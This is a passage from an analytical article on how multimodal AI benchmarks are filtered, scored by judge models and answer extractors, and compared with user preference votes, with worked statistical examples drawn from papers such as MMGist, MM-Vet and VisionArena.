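
| Filter | A question is removed if | Removed | Left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Five models average above 50% without the image (80% for yes/no questions) | 9,465 | 13,785 |
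| Saturation | Twelve models average above 90% with the image | 4,954 | 8,831 |
| Faults | Most of five judge models and then human experts find it faulty | 1,569 | 7,262 |

For the first filter, each of the five models answered every question eight times. Their average accuracy without images was 51.2% on MMMU and 66.7% on AI2D, the set of questions about school science diagrams. Lucky guesses affect this filter less than B-Clean, which removes a question if any model answers it correctly. Even if each of the five models picked one option at random and repeated it all eight times, the filter would remove only about 10% of four-option questions.

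The twelve models in the second filter came from five companies, ranged from lightweight to flagship versions, and answered each question eight times. Before any filtering, 49.7% of the questions had an average accuracy above 90%. The saturation filter removed 74.1% of the remaining questions from CountBench, a counting test, but none from ZeroBench, a test designed to be extremely hard.

The third filter began with five automatic rules, which flagged 5,477 questions. For example, a question was flagged if all twelve models failed it, if most of them gave the same answer and it differed from the reference answer, or if the scoring program found an answer in fewer than half of the replies. Five models from different companies then judged each flagged question twice, the second time with all the first verdicts as input. If at least three agreed on a fault, the question went to human experts.

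All twelve models failed 695 of the original 23,250 questions. Manual checks found 27.8% of these defective, so most were hard rather than faulty. The 27.8% isn't an error rate for the whole pool, because it applies only to the questions most likely to be faulty.

The third filter removed 1,569 questions, or 6.7% of the pool, which is a better rough estimate of the share with wrong reference answers. Models seldom agree with a wrong reference answer, so most of these questions should have reached the third filter. The estimate also includes ambiguous questions and scoring problems. It misses wrong answers that the models have memorized, because the first two filters would remove those questions as too easy.

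Only 15.7% of the MMMU questions remained after filtering, compared with 96.0% of ZeroBench. The MMGist team attributes such differences to question quality, but this is too harsh on MMMU. A question that every current model can answer may still be good, and MMMU is partly meant to test answering from subject knowledge. The filtered set is also small. If the team started with the 900 validation questions, about 141 are left, and a score near 50% would have a margin of error of 8 points.

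### Why the ranking barely changed

The team then compared 27 models on the full pool and on the filtered set. Scores fell by an average of 20.3 points, but the order stayed nearly the same. The usual measure of agreement is Spearman's rank correlation:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank changes) / (n × (n² − 1))

Here n is the number of models. Most moved one place or not at all, and the largest move was four places. The squared changes add up to 50, so the correlation is 1 − 300 / 19,656, or 0.98. The table shows the first eight models, with scores in percent.

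| | Full pool | Filtered set | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.3 | 65.2 | 1 → 1 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 74.4 | 60.1 | 2 → 2 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro | 73.6 | 57.7 | 3 → 3 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Lite | 71.5 | 54.3 | 4 → 4 |
| GPT-5 | 70.0 | 49.8 | 5 → 8 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 69.6 | 54.1 | 6 → 5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 69.6 | 50.6 | 7 → 7 |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 69.6 | 51.3 | 8 → 6 |

Among these eight models alone, the correlation between the rankings on the full pool and the filtered set is 0.83. Among the four in places five to eight, it is −0.4. Those four scored within 0.4 points of each other on the full pool, so their order there was close to arbitrary.

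The figure of 0.98 mostly reflects the wide range of model scores, from 39.7% to 77.3% on the full pool. Almost any reasonable selection of questions would rank the weakest models below the strongest. *DatBench* found that random selections also reproduce a ranking quickly, so it calls rank correlation a "low-bar" measure. Every question in the filtered set is also in the full pool, so comparing the retained questions with the removed ones would be a stricter test.

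MMGist also reports that filtering improved discrimination between models by 78%. It measures discrimination as the standard deviation of the models' scores divided by their mean. This ratio rose from 0.15 to 0.28, mostly because the mean fell. The standard deviation grew by only about 20%, from 9.6 to 11.5 points, while the smaller number of questions made the sampling error about 1.8 times as large. The filtered set takes less compute to run and probably separates models better than a random selection of the same size, but it is less precise than the full pool.

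These results are compatible with those of Asadi and colleagues, whose filter reversed second and third place by narrow margins on two of three benchmarks. They compared only three models, so swapping two adjacent models lowers the rank correlation to 0.5. With 27 models, the same swap lowers it only to 0.999. A filter can therefore preserve the broad ranking and still change which of two similar models scores higher.

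### Finding uninformative questions with statistics

*DatBench* scores each question by the correlation, across models, between the result on that question (0 or 1) and the model's overall score. In the invented example below, four models have overall scores of 50%, 60%, 70% and 80%.

| Question | Models that answer correctly | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Informative | 70% and 80% | 0.89 |
| Noisy | 50% and 80% | 0 |
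| Possibly faulty | 50% and 60% | −0.89 |
| Saturated | All four | Undefined |

The third question may have a wrong reference answer, but a weaker model may also have memorized it. *DatBench* mentions leaked test items as one possible cause of negative correlations, along with misleading cues in the text and sensitivity to the prompt.

Item response theory, the branch of educational testing that includes the Rasch model, estimates the ability of each model and the properties of each question together. A common version adds a discrimination value to the Rasch formula:

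probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e^(−discrimination × (ability − difficulty)))

If two models have abilities of 0 and 1, and a question has a difficulty of 0.5 and a discrimination of 2, the weaker model has a 27% chance of answering correctly and the stronger one 73%. If the question's discrimination is 0.2 instead, the chances are 48% and 52%, so the question barely helps to tell the models apart.

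Uebayashi, Masui and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Cross-Modal Reasoning Ability and Problem Characteristics with Multimodal Item Response Theory*, extended this method to images. They tested 24 models on MMMU's 900 validation questions and 23 of them on 1,000 questions from SEED-Bench. Each model got every question in four forms: complete, without the image, without the text, and without either. The method divides ability into parts:

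ability on the complete question = base + image + text + cross-modal

The cross-modal part is the ability to combine image and text, and it counts only when both are present. Suppose model A's parts are 0.5, 0.2, 1.2 and 0.1, and model B's are 0.5, 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0. Both have a total ability of 2.0, so they would get similar scores on the complete questions. Without the images, A's ability falls to 1.7 and B's to 0.8.

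On MMMU, the best model had high cross-modal ability, while the second and third relied mostly on text. Similar scores can therefore come from different abilities. The estimates for single questions are less certain, because the method fits eight values to each question from at most 96 right-or-wrong answers. It also does not allow negative discrimination, so a question that stronger models fail more often than weaker ones looks uninformative rather than suspicious.

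Uebayashi and colleagues compared their results with those of crowd workers, who answered 200 questions from each benchmark with the image, the text or both. On SEED-Bench, questions rated as more cross-modal were somewhat more likely to need both the image and the text (a correlation of 0.35). On MMMU, there was almost no relationship (0.08 to 0.09), perhaps partly because the workers found MMMU too hard and agreed little with each other.

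Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?*, had people label 1,000 questions from each of MMMU, SEED-Bench and ScienceQA by whether a person could answer from the image alone, the text alone, either one, or only both together. One question asks for the capital of Wyoming and shows a map with the state highlighted. Their method classed it as answerable from either the text or the map, because each identifies the state.

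The method first uses a question's content to estimate where the useful information lies, then adjusts this estimate using models' answers to the four forms. The table shows the percentage of the time each of three methods matched the human label. Random labels would match about 25% of the time.

| | MMMU | SEED-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Direct comparison of models' accuracy on the four forms | 50.3 | 38.8 |
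| Method of Uebayashi and colleagues | 48.6 | 61.8 |
| Method of Zhang and colleagues | 54.8 | 68.5 |

On MMMU, the most elaborate method was only 4.5 points better than a direct comparison and was wrong on almost half of the questions, so it is too unreliable for deciding which individual questions to delete. The human labels are also uncertain, since whether the text is enough to answer a question depends on what the annotator knows. For example, an annotator who has forgotten the capital of Wyoming can't name it from the text or from the map.

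### One general ability or several

A single benchmark score is easiest to justify if one general ability explains most of the differences between models. Factor analysis tests this by checking whether a few hidden abilities could produce the observed correlations between tests. If only one ability mattered, the correlation between two tests would be the product of how strongly each depends on it. If those strengths were 0.9 and 0.8, for example, the correlation would be 0.72. All tests that depend positively on the ability would also correlate positively.

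*DatBench* reports correlations between nine skills across 26 small models, but not a factor analysis. Its general category, which includes MMMU-Pro, correlates at 0.90 with chart reading and 0.76 with mathematics. These high correlations are consistent with a shared ability, but they could also arise because larger models are better at several separate skills. A single ability can't explain the correlation of −0.29 between locating objects in an image and understanding documents.

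But the negative figure may be misleading. Four Qwen2.5 models scored at most 0.5% on locating objects but between 63% and 71% on documents. The near-zero scores suggest that the models gave coordinates in a format the scoring program didn't accept.

Scores on MMGist's filtered set give clearer evidence of separate abilities. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5-27B have almost the same average across its seven categories (47.2% and 47.3%), but Claude Sonnet 4.6 scores 13.2 points higher on expert knowledge and 9.6 points lower on spatial understanding. Someone choosing between them by average alone would miss the difference that matters most for their use.

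### What a one-point lead means

The two highest scores in the September 2026 table for MMMU-Pro, 90.64% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 89.88% for Claude Opus 5, are 13 questions apart. Because both models answered the same 1,730 questions, the margin of error on their difference depends on how often exactly one of them was right. If d is the share of such questions, then for a small lead:

95% margin on the difference ≈ 2 × √(d / 1,730)

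A one-point lead exceeds this margin only if the two models differ on fewer than about 4.3% of the questions, or 75 questions. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would differ on about 18% of the questions, and the margin would be about 2 points. On MMMU's 900 validation questions, a one-point lead would be clear only if the models differed on about 20 questions or fewer.

Wrong reference answers matter more as scores rise. If 3% of MMMU-Pro's reference answers were wrong, 52 questions would be affected. Those could account for about a third of the 162 misses by the leader, Claude Fable 5.1, compared with a twelfth of GPT-4o's 623 misses in 2024. At the error rate estimated for MMLU, 112 questions would be affected, which could account for more than two thirds of Claude Fable 5.1's misses. A model that had memorized 17 of the wrong answers would score about one percentage point higher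 than an equally capable model that had not.

Ambiguous questions can also separate equally good models, though usually by less. If 5% of the questions had two defensible answers and each model chose between them at random, the scores of two otherwise identical models would typically differ by about five questions. A gap of 13 or more, like the one between first and second place, would occur only about one time in twenty.

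## Scoring open answers with a judge model

Most MMMU and SEED-Bench questions are multiple choice, so a program can check the replies against an answer key. MM-Vet's 218 questions require free-text answers, so a second model has to grade each reply. A lenient judge model raises scores, and one that is more lenient with some models than others can also change their ranking.

### How MM-Vet grades a reply

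For each item, GPT-4 receives the question, the reference answer and the tested model's reply, but not the image. It then scores the reply's correctness from 0.0 to 1.0 in steps of 0.1, using seven graded examples in the prompt as a guide. Reference answers can join elements with AND, meaning a fully correct reply must include all of them, or with OR, meaning any one is enough.

Five of the examples are replies to one question, which asks for x in an equation. The reference answer is "−1 AND −5".

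| Reply | Score |
|---|---|
| x = 3 | 0.0 |
| x = −1 | 0.5 |
| x = −5 | 0.5 |
| x = −5 or 5 | 0.5 |
| x = −1 or x = −5 | 1.0 |

The reply "−5 or 5" gets the same half point as "−5", so adding a wrong value doesn't lower the score. The prompt has no rule for a reply that lists both correct values among several wrong ones. A judge could reasonably give such a reply full marks, which would reward hedging.

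The last two examples are longer replies that explain a joke about the misleading names of Iceland and Greenland. One gets 0.4 because it leaves out the punchline, that the names give someone trust issues, while the other includes it and gets 1.0. The higher-scoring reply is also about three times as long, so the pair may bias the judge toward longer explanations.

A program then has to find the score in the judge's reply. *ESC* (2026), a paper on self-correction in vision-language models that still uses MM-Vet, does this by searching for a decimal number.

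Because the judge isn't given the image, it depends entirely on the reference answer for what the image shows. If the reference is wrong or leaves out a valid alternative, the judge is unlikely to detect the error. It may also accept an invented detail in a long reply, such as a hat that nobody in the picture is wearing, if the reference doesn't mention hats.

### Agreement with human graders

Yu and colleagues compared several possible judge models with human scorers on 138 questions that have objective answers. For each judge, they averaged the absolute difference between its score and the human score across replies. The average ranges from 0, if the judge always matches the human scores, to 1 at worst.

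| Grader | Average gap |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 (0613, the version from June 2023) | 0.042 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.137 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.144 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.173 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.178 |
| Keyword matching | 0.273 |
| LLaMA-2-70B | 0.316 |

GPT-4's scores were clearly the closest to the human graders' scores. But all 138 replies came from one system, MM-ReAct-GPT-4, in which GPT-4 uses image tools and writes the answer, so GPT-4 was grading its own writing. The small gap between its scores and the human ones limits how much it can have favored itself on these questions, but the test can't show whether it would be equally accurate, or stricter, with replies from another company's model.

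The check also omits 80 of the 218 questions, presumably those with long answers that people grade less consistently. Such questions leave the most room for subjective grading.

The average gap doesn't show the direction of the errors either. A gap of 0.042 would have raised the system's score by 4.2 points if GPT-4 had always graded too high, but the total would have been right if the high and low grades had balanced out.

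The graded examples in the prompt helped a little, reducing GPT-4's gap from 0.063 to 0.042. That difference is equivalent to about three completely misgraded replies out of 138.

Keyword matching did badly because a correct reply can use different words from the reference. *Automated Generation of Challenging Multiple-Choice Questions for Vision Language Model Evaluation* (2025) found the same problem on VQA-v2, even when models were asked for short answers. About 66% of GPT-4o's errors under the official rules were scoring failures rather than real mistakes. The rule-based scores had a correlation of only 0.09 with those of a model-based grader.

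### Errors outside the published margin

GPT-4's grades vary slightly even at temperature 0, the setting meant to make its output as repeatable as possible. MM-Vet's published margins of 0.1 to 0.6 points cover only this variation, measured across five gradings. They leave out the much larger error from the choice of questions, which is about 6 points if scores on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.45.

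A consistent bias in the judge wouldn't appear in either margin. If GPT-4 gave every long reply an extra tenth of a point, it would do so in all five gradings. Only a comparison with human graders, or at least with different judges, could reveal the bias.

### MM-Vet v2

*MM-Vet v2* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added 299 questions to MM-Vet's original 218, for a total of 517. It also added a seventh ability, understanding sequences of images and text. In one new item, four captioned pictures form a joke about the cost of owning a dog, and the model has to explain the story.

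The judge is again GPT-4 (0613), with the same seven examples and a marker that shows where each image belongs in the question. It still doesn't see the images. One item asks how many feet some animals have. GPT-4V answered 14 because it also counted a rabbit's reflection in a mirror, and the judge can mark this wrong only because the reference gives the correct answer, 10.

For questions with long answers, GPT-4V drafted the reference answers, which experts then corrected and rephrased. These references probably still reflect some of GPT-4V's choices about what to mention, which could raise the scores of GPT-4V and models trained on its output.

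Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first with 71.8 points and GPT-4o second with 71.0. The benchmark doesn't establish which model is better, because with 517 questions and the same assumed spread, the sampling margin for a single score is about 4 points. The published margin for each score is only 0.2 points, which makes the lead look clearer than it is.

### What happens when the judge changes

Many published MM-Vet scores come from testing toolkits, such as the commonly used VLMEvalKit, rather than from the benchmark's own grader. *VLMEvalKit* (2024) lists MM-Vet under "subjective evaluation". The InternVL team, which develops a family of open vision-language models, warns that its own code uses GPT-4 (0613) as the judge while VLMEvalKit uses GPT-4 Turbo, so scores can differ notably.

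The table shows MM-Vet scores for four models. The first column comes from the MM-Vet v2 paper, which also lists scores on the original benchmark. The other two columns come from InternVL.

| | Listed with MM-Vet v2 | GPT-4 (0613) | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 69.3 | – | 69.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.2 | – | 66.0 |
| InternVL2-76B | 64.4 | 69.8 | 65.7 |
| InternVL2-40B | 61.8 | 68.5 | 65.5 |

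In InternVL's results, GPT-4 Turbo scored the two InternVL2 models 3 to 4 points lower than GPT-4 (0613) did. According to InternVL's page for a smaller model, the two judges' scores came from different toolkits, so part of the gap may come from how each toolkit prompted the InternVL2 models.

Mixing scores from different judges can change a ranking. InternVL2-76B's 69.8 with the older judge is higher than GPT-4o's 69.1 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge for both models, InternVL2-76B is 3.4 points behind GPT-4o.

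The order of the two commercial models is no more stable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads GPT-4o by 4.9 points in the first column and trails it by 3.1 in the last. Before editing MM-Vet's questions, Yang and colleagues measured 70.77 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.94 for GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's three scores span more than 8 points. All three tests used the same benchmark, so the choice of questions can't explain the spread.

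The difference probably has other causes besides the judge. InternVL2-40B scores 61.8 in the first column and 68.5 in the second, although GPT-4 (0613), the standard judge for MM-Vet, probably assigned both scores. The model's replies may have differed, for example because of the prompt or the image resolution. In the original MM-Vet paper, Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4V for "a short and concise response", an instruction that another tester might leave out.

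Neither judge now seems to be publicly available. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 23 October 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4 (0613) and GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the replacement. By November, OpenAI no longer listed either model among its upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with both having been shut down. Switching to GPT-4o or GPT-4.1 would help only briefly, since OpenAI plans to shut down both on 14 January 2027.

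Anyone adding a new model to the old MM-Vet table therefore has to use a different judge, so the new score won't be directly comparable. The best solution is to regrade the older models' replies with the new judge, which is possible only if someone saved them. A judge with public weights would avoid the problem, because anyone could keep a copy.

*Generative Representational Instruction Tuning*, a 2024 paper on text-only models, replaced GPT-4 with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge on MT-Bench, a test of chat replies, and the average score for the same replies fell from 3.36 to 2.48 out of 10. The two open judge models it tried often failed to give any score. The paper recommends comparing two replies instead of scoring each one, because there is no objective difference between a 3 and a 4.

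### Judges that see the image

Newer evaluations often show the judge the image, sometimes without a reference answer. The judge can then check details that a reference leaves out, but it can also misread the image.

Agreement between such judges can be high. *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) had GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash grade 250 replies to questions about images. Correlations between pairs of judges ranged from 0.86 to 0.90. Four people then rated how appropriate GPT-5 mini's judgments were, and the paper reports a correlation of 0.82 with human judgment. Most disagreements came from superficial keyword matching or too much leniency.

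These figures probably overstate the agreement on an ordinary benchmark. The sample had 50 replies from each fifth of the scoring range, and it is easier to agree on the order of replies when some are very good and others very bad. The people were also rating a judgment they had already seen, which can pull their opinion towards it. The four judges could also agree because they all make the same mistake.

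Lee, Park and Im (2026), in *MM-JudgeBias*, tested whether judges use the image at all. They collected 1,804 samples and had 26 models score replies from 1 to 10, without a reference answer. They then removed or replaced part of the input and asked for a new score. The image might become a black rectangle, for example, or a picture from an unrelated sample. A good judge should then lower its score, because the image no longer supports the reply. They measured this as:

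score reduction = (original score − new score) / (original score − 1)

A fall from 9 to 3 gives 6/8, or 0.75. A fall to the lowest score gives 1, and no change or a rise gives 0. The table shows the average reduction for five of the judges, all but LLaVA-Critic with extended reasoning turned on.

| Judge | Image blacked out | Image swapped | Image and question removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.988 |
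| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.680 | 0.959 | 0.917 |
| o3 | 0.276 | 0.337 | 0.596 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.192 | 0.296 | 0.200 |
| LLaVA-Critic-72B | 0.147 | 0.250 | 0.373 |
| Average of all judges | 0.287 | 0.516 | 0.547 |

GPT-5.1 lowered its scores by only a fifth of the possible amount when it had neither the image nor the question. It must have based most of its grades on how plausible the replies sounded. The large differences between leading models show that general ability is a poor predictor of how well a model judges.

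Some of these cases may be impossible to grade, so Lee and colleagues repeated the test with three judges that could decline to give a score. The judges declined in 6.5% to 26% of cases. Leaving out those cases lowered the overall reliability scores slightly, by 0.02 to 0.05. But a judge that declines because the image is missing is right to do so, and leaving out these cases excludes some of its correct decisions. A benchmark that allows judges to decline could therefore be more reliable than these figures suggest.

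MM-Vet gives its judge a reference answer instead of the image, so the problem doesn't apply directly. It matters most when a tester has no reference answer and relies on the judge to examine the image.

A judge may also read the image correctly and still accept a false reply. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) distinguishes this error from misreading the image by asking the judge directly about the visual detail in question. A judge that answers wrongly has misread the image, while one that answers correctly but had approved a reply contradicting that detail accepted the reply because its text was plausible.

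Lee and colleagues also tested for three biases already known from text-only judges. When they made a reply longer without changing its meaning, some judges strongly preferred the longer version. This effect was larger than that of changing the order in which the judge saw two replies. Judges also tended to score their own replies higher than those of other models. One possible reason is a preference for their own style, and another is shared errors. A judge that misreads a picture the same way as the model it is grading will accept the mistake, and this is most likely when the two are the same model or closely related.

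### What makes judges more reliable

A judge model catches many more errors when it has a reference answer. *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024) planted errors in text-only replies and checked whether GPT-4 Turbo lowered its score. Without a reference, GPT-4 Turbo didn't lower the score for most of the replies, except on reasoning tasks. With a reference, it did much better but still missed a notable number.

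Detailed grading instructions are less dependable. In the same study, GPT-4 Turbo did better with simple prompts than with explicit rubrics. Lee and colleagues found that explaining each part of the 1-to-10 scale changed the overall reliability of three judges by less than 0.02. Having the judge break down the task and inspect the question, image and reply in turn worked better, raising reliability from 0.612 to 0.645 for GPT-5 mini and from 0.660 to 0.726 for Qwen3-VL-8B, but only from 0.647 to 0.653 for LLaVA-Critic-7B.

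Training a model as a judge has mixed results. The judge-trained LLaVA-Critic-72B reacted less to a missing or swapped image than most ordinary models, and it was less reliable overall than its 7-billion-parameter version. *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* trained a 7-billion-parameter judge specifically to correct this weakness and reports reducing it substantially. General training in grading may not be enough if the examples rarely require the judge to check the picture.

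Yu and colleagues found that using several judges made MM-Vet's grading worse. GPT-4 alone differed from the human scores by 0.042 on average. The difference rose to 0.090 when they combined GPT-4 with Claude 3 Opus, and to 0.150 with a panel of five models.

These results follow almost entirely from the arithmetic. The gap for GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus together is the average of their separate gaps, (0.042 + 0.137) / 2, and the same holds for every other combination in the paper. This always happens when the correct score is 0 or 1. A reply that deserves 1 can only be scored too low, so the judges' errors can't cancel out, and averaging can't beat the best judge. A majority vote could, and so could averaging on replies that deserve partial credit, but the experiment didn't test either.

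### Multiple-choice answers also need a scorer

A multiple-choice score also depends on how the tester reads the reply, because models often explain their choice instead of giving only a letter. If a model replies, "A closed valve rules out B, so the answer is C, not D," it has chosen C, but a rule that takes the first standalone capital letter would record A, and one that takes the last would record D.

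| Extraction rule | Letter found |
|---|---|
| First capital letter that matches an option | A |
| Letter after "the answer is" | C |
| Last capital letter that matches an option | D |

The first rule matches the word "A" as if it were an option. The second works here but would match nothing if the model had written "I choose C".

This is how the same saved MMMU replies in *Learning to Look* scored 8.9% under one set of rules and 55.1% under another. The better set first looks for the last explicit answer phrase, then for a bold option letter, and then applies the toolkit's own rule to the end of the reply. *Learning to Look* used these rules for every model, which matters because strict rules penalize models that write long replies.

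Studies of text-only models show that this isn't rare. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three extraction rules to one fixed set of replies and got scores from 54.59% to 90.37%. *Finding Answers in Thought Matters* (2025) compared five rules on five reasoning models and found that the choice of rule significantly affected the results.

Some testers avoid reading replies by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to the option letters. This can underestimate what the model knows if the scoring method doesn't suit the prompt format. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, a Qwen3 model scored 75.80% on MMLU with a plain prompt that included five worked examples. The same model scored 21.10%, below the 25% expected from guessing, when the test wrapped the question in the model's chat format and looked for a letter at the very start of the reply.

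Language models are better than fixed rules at identifying which option a model chose. According to VLMEvalKit's *Quickstart* guide, the toolkit uses a judge model for this if the user has supplied an access key, and otherwise searches for matching letters or words. Two people can therefore get different scores from the same toolkit and model if only one of them has supplied a key.

A model used to extract answers should not improve them. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) gives its extractor the tested model's reply and the answer options, and instructs it not to solve the question again or guess a missing answer. Without this instruction, a capable extractor could supply the right letter where the tested model had given none. Refusals and unclear replies count as wrong.

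Extracting the chosen option from a reply is much easier than grading an explanation. *SEAM* (2025) compared a 7-billion-parameter extractor with one ten times as large on replies from GPT-4o, and found their results consistent. A multiple-choice benchmark with a carefully checked extractor therefore has much less scoring error than MM-Vet, though it gives models more chances to guess.

### Whether open answers resist memorization

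There doesn't seem to be a published experiment that leaks the same questions in multiple-choice and open-answer formats and compares the effect. A simple version would be to train one copy of a model on the questions, keep a clean copy, and test both copies with and without answer options. Until someone does this, the case for open answers rests on reasoning and indirect evidence.

Open answers reduce shortcuts. A model can't guess among four options, rule out implausible ones or choose the longest. Remembering only the letter of the correct option doesn't help either, because the model has to produce the answer itself.

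This last advantage may be small. In the MM-Detect team's tests, about two thirds of the gain from leaked ScienceQA questions remained when the answer options were shuffled, and some of what those models had learned would probably help with open questions too. Training on the test items raised scores in the team's caption test, so open formats can also leak.

MM-Vet's grading does not protect against memorization. A model that repeats the reference answer gets full marks whether or not it used the image. If it remembers only half of a two-part answer, it can still get half a point, whereas a multiple-choice test would give it credit only if that memory led it to the right option.

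MM-Vet v2 makes a rough check possible, because it mixes old questions with new ones. If the original 218 questions contributed the score listed for MM-Vet, the score on the 299 new questions must be:

score on new questions = (517 × MM-Vet v2 score − 218 × MM-Vet score) / 299

| | Original questions | New questions (calculated) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-76B | 64.4 | 71.3 | +6.9 |
| GPT-4o | 69.3 | 72.2 | +2.9 |
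| GPT-4V | 67.7 | 65.3 | −2.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74.2 | 70.1 | −4.1 |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 66.6 | 47.9 | −18.7 |
| InternVL 1.5 | 62.8 | 43.3 | −19.5 |

The margin of error on each change is about 8 points, so only the last two falls are clear. The new image sequences are a simpler explanation for them than memorized answers to the old questions, though either could have caused them. On sequence questions, Qwen-VL-Max scored 27.3 and InternVL 1.5 scored 37.6, compared with 62.2 for GPT-4V. The calculation also assumes that the testers used the same replies and the same judge for both scores, which is uncertain because MM-Vet scores vary so much between sources. Scoring the new single-image questions separately would be a better test.

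Leaks can be easier to detect in open answers than in multiple-choice ones. A memorized letter looks the same as one the model worked out, but a long reply that repeats the reference answer's exact wording, including any odd phrases or mistakes, is hard to explain without a leak. MM-Vet's judge scores such a reply 1.0 without recording the match, so a tester would have to compare the saved replies with the reference answers separately.

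## Benchmark rank compared with user preference and real work

Even a benchmark free of leaks, shortcuts and scoring errors can poorly predict which model will help someone read invoices or X-rays. Predictive validity is how closely higher benchmark scores go with better results in actual use. Testing it requires comparing the same models' benchmark scores with a measure of their success in use, such as users' votes or experts' judgments of finished work.

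A benchmark that ranks two models correctly can help someone choose between them. But deciding whether to use a model at all requires knowing how well it does the job, because even the best of several models can still fail most of the time.

### What a correlation across models can show

The usual evidence linking benchmark rank to user preference and real work is a correlation across models, which is easy to misread when newer models are better at almost everything. The six models below are invented.

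| Model | Release year | Benchmark score | Success in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2024 | 40% | 30% |
| B | 2024 | 44% | 26% |
| C | 2025 | 60% | 50% |
| D | 2025 | 64% | 46% |
| E | 2026 | 80% | 70% |
| F | 2026 | 84% | 66% |

Benchmark score has a rank correlation of 0.83 with success in use, but release year alone has a higher correlation (0.96). In every pair of models from the same year, the model with the higher benchmark score is less successful in use.

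A high correlation shows that a benchmark can separate weak models from strong ones, but not that it measures the ability the work requires or that training a model to score higher will make it more useful. Stricter tests would compare models of similar age and size, or change one model's training and measure its benchmark score and usefulness again.

### Votes on real image conversations

Lu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *WildVision*, collected votes on a public website where users upload an image and ask about it. Two models reply, the user votes for the better reply, and the site then reveals their names. By late May 2024 the site had 8,076 votes and ranked 22 models. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which the gap between two ratings predicts how often the higher-rated model wins:

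expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

A model wins about 51% of the time with a 10-point lead, 64% with a 100-point lead, and 91% with a 400-point lead.

Among the existing benchmarks that Lu and colleagues compared with user votes, MM-Vet's ranking of models was closest to the users' ranking, followed by those of MMMU and MMStar. SEED-Bench doesn't seem to have been included. MM-Vet may have done best because its free-text answers are more like conversation than multiple-choice answers are.

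Their leaderboard also gives MMMU scores for 19 of the 22 models, which is enough to calculate how well MMMU predicts the votes.

| Models | Number | Rank correlation between MMMU and votes |
|---|---|---|
| All with an MMMU score | 19 | 0.81 |
| MMMU above 45% | 8 | 0.76 |
| MMMU below 40% | 11 | 0.22 |

MMMU scores separated the stronger group of models from the weaker one well but poorly predicted the order within the weaker group. Much of this is due to CogVLM, which had the second-lowest MMMU score of the 19 models but ranked eighth in the votes. Without it, the correlation in the weaker group rises to 0.51. With or without CogVLM, the group has too few models for a precise correlation.

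Chou, Dunlap and colleagues (2024), in *VisionArena*, released a larger collection of 30,000 comparisons from about 14,000 users of Chatbot Arena, a similar website. In an experiment closer to the stricter test, they also trained one copy of an open model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, on 100,000 conversations from the site and another on 100,000 examples from LLaVA-Instruct, an older training set. The table compares both copies with the version tuned by Meta, the model's developer. WildVision-Bench is a set of 500 user questions on which a judge model predicts which reply people would prefer.

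| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision tuned on | MMMU | WildVision-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Instruct | 27.9 | 10.4 |
| VisionArena conversations | 43.0 | 56.9 |
| Meta's own data | 50.7 | 47.2 |

Replacing the older training set with real conversations raised both the MMMU score and the predicted preference score. Meta's version scored 7.7 points higher on MMMU than the conversation-trained version, but 9.7 points lower on predicted preference. Imitating strong chat models probably taught the conversation-trained version to reply in a style people like, without teaching it as much about college-level subjects such as chemistry. Meta reported its own scores, so differences in testing could explain part of the gap.

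Users of different websites don't agree completely either. The WildVision-Bench ranking had a correlation of 0.94 with votes on the site that supplied its questions, but only 0.80 with votes on Chatbot Arena. Chou and colleagues' 500-question benchmark, built from Chatbot Arena conversations, had a correlation of 0.97 with Chatbot Arena votes.

Chatbot Arena's image leaderboard has since become the largest of its kind. It began in June 2024 with 17,429 votes collected over two weeks, according to LMSYS's *The Multimodal Arena is Here!* (2024). On 13 March 2026, the site, now called Arena, listed 694,202 votes on 102 models (Arena, 2026). The aggregator CodeSOTA (2026) lists that month's top four as Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash.

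The leader's rating was 1288, with a margin of 8 points, and its true rank could have been from first to fourth. It would be expected to win only 57% of votes against the model in twelfth place, rated 1240, and 91% against the model in last place, rated 883. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) lists Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra as added in September and Claude Opus 5.5 in October. There doesn't seem to be a published correlation between the current leaderboard and MMMU.

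### What votes leave out

User votes are fairly consistent with expert opinion. In a sample of 100 VisionArena comparisons, users and experts chose the same winner 72% of the time, excluding ties, and experts agreed with each other 77% of the time. The experts were PhD students who chose the reply they preferred, so this agreement doesn't show that either group noticed factual mistakes. Chou and colleagues stress that their data measure preference rather than accuracy. A user who asks which mushroom is in a photo often can't tell a right answer from a confident wrong one.

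Style also affects votes. To measure this, Chou and colleagues added style to the statistical model that produces the ratings:

log-odds of winning = difference in strength + sum of (weight × difference in each style feature)

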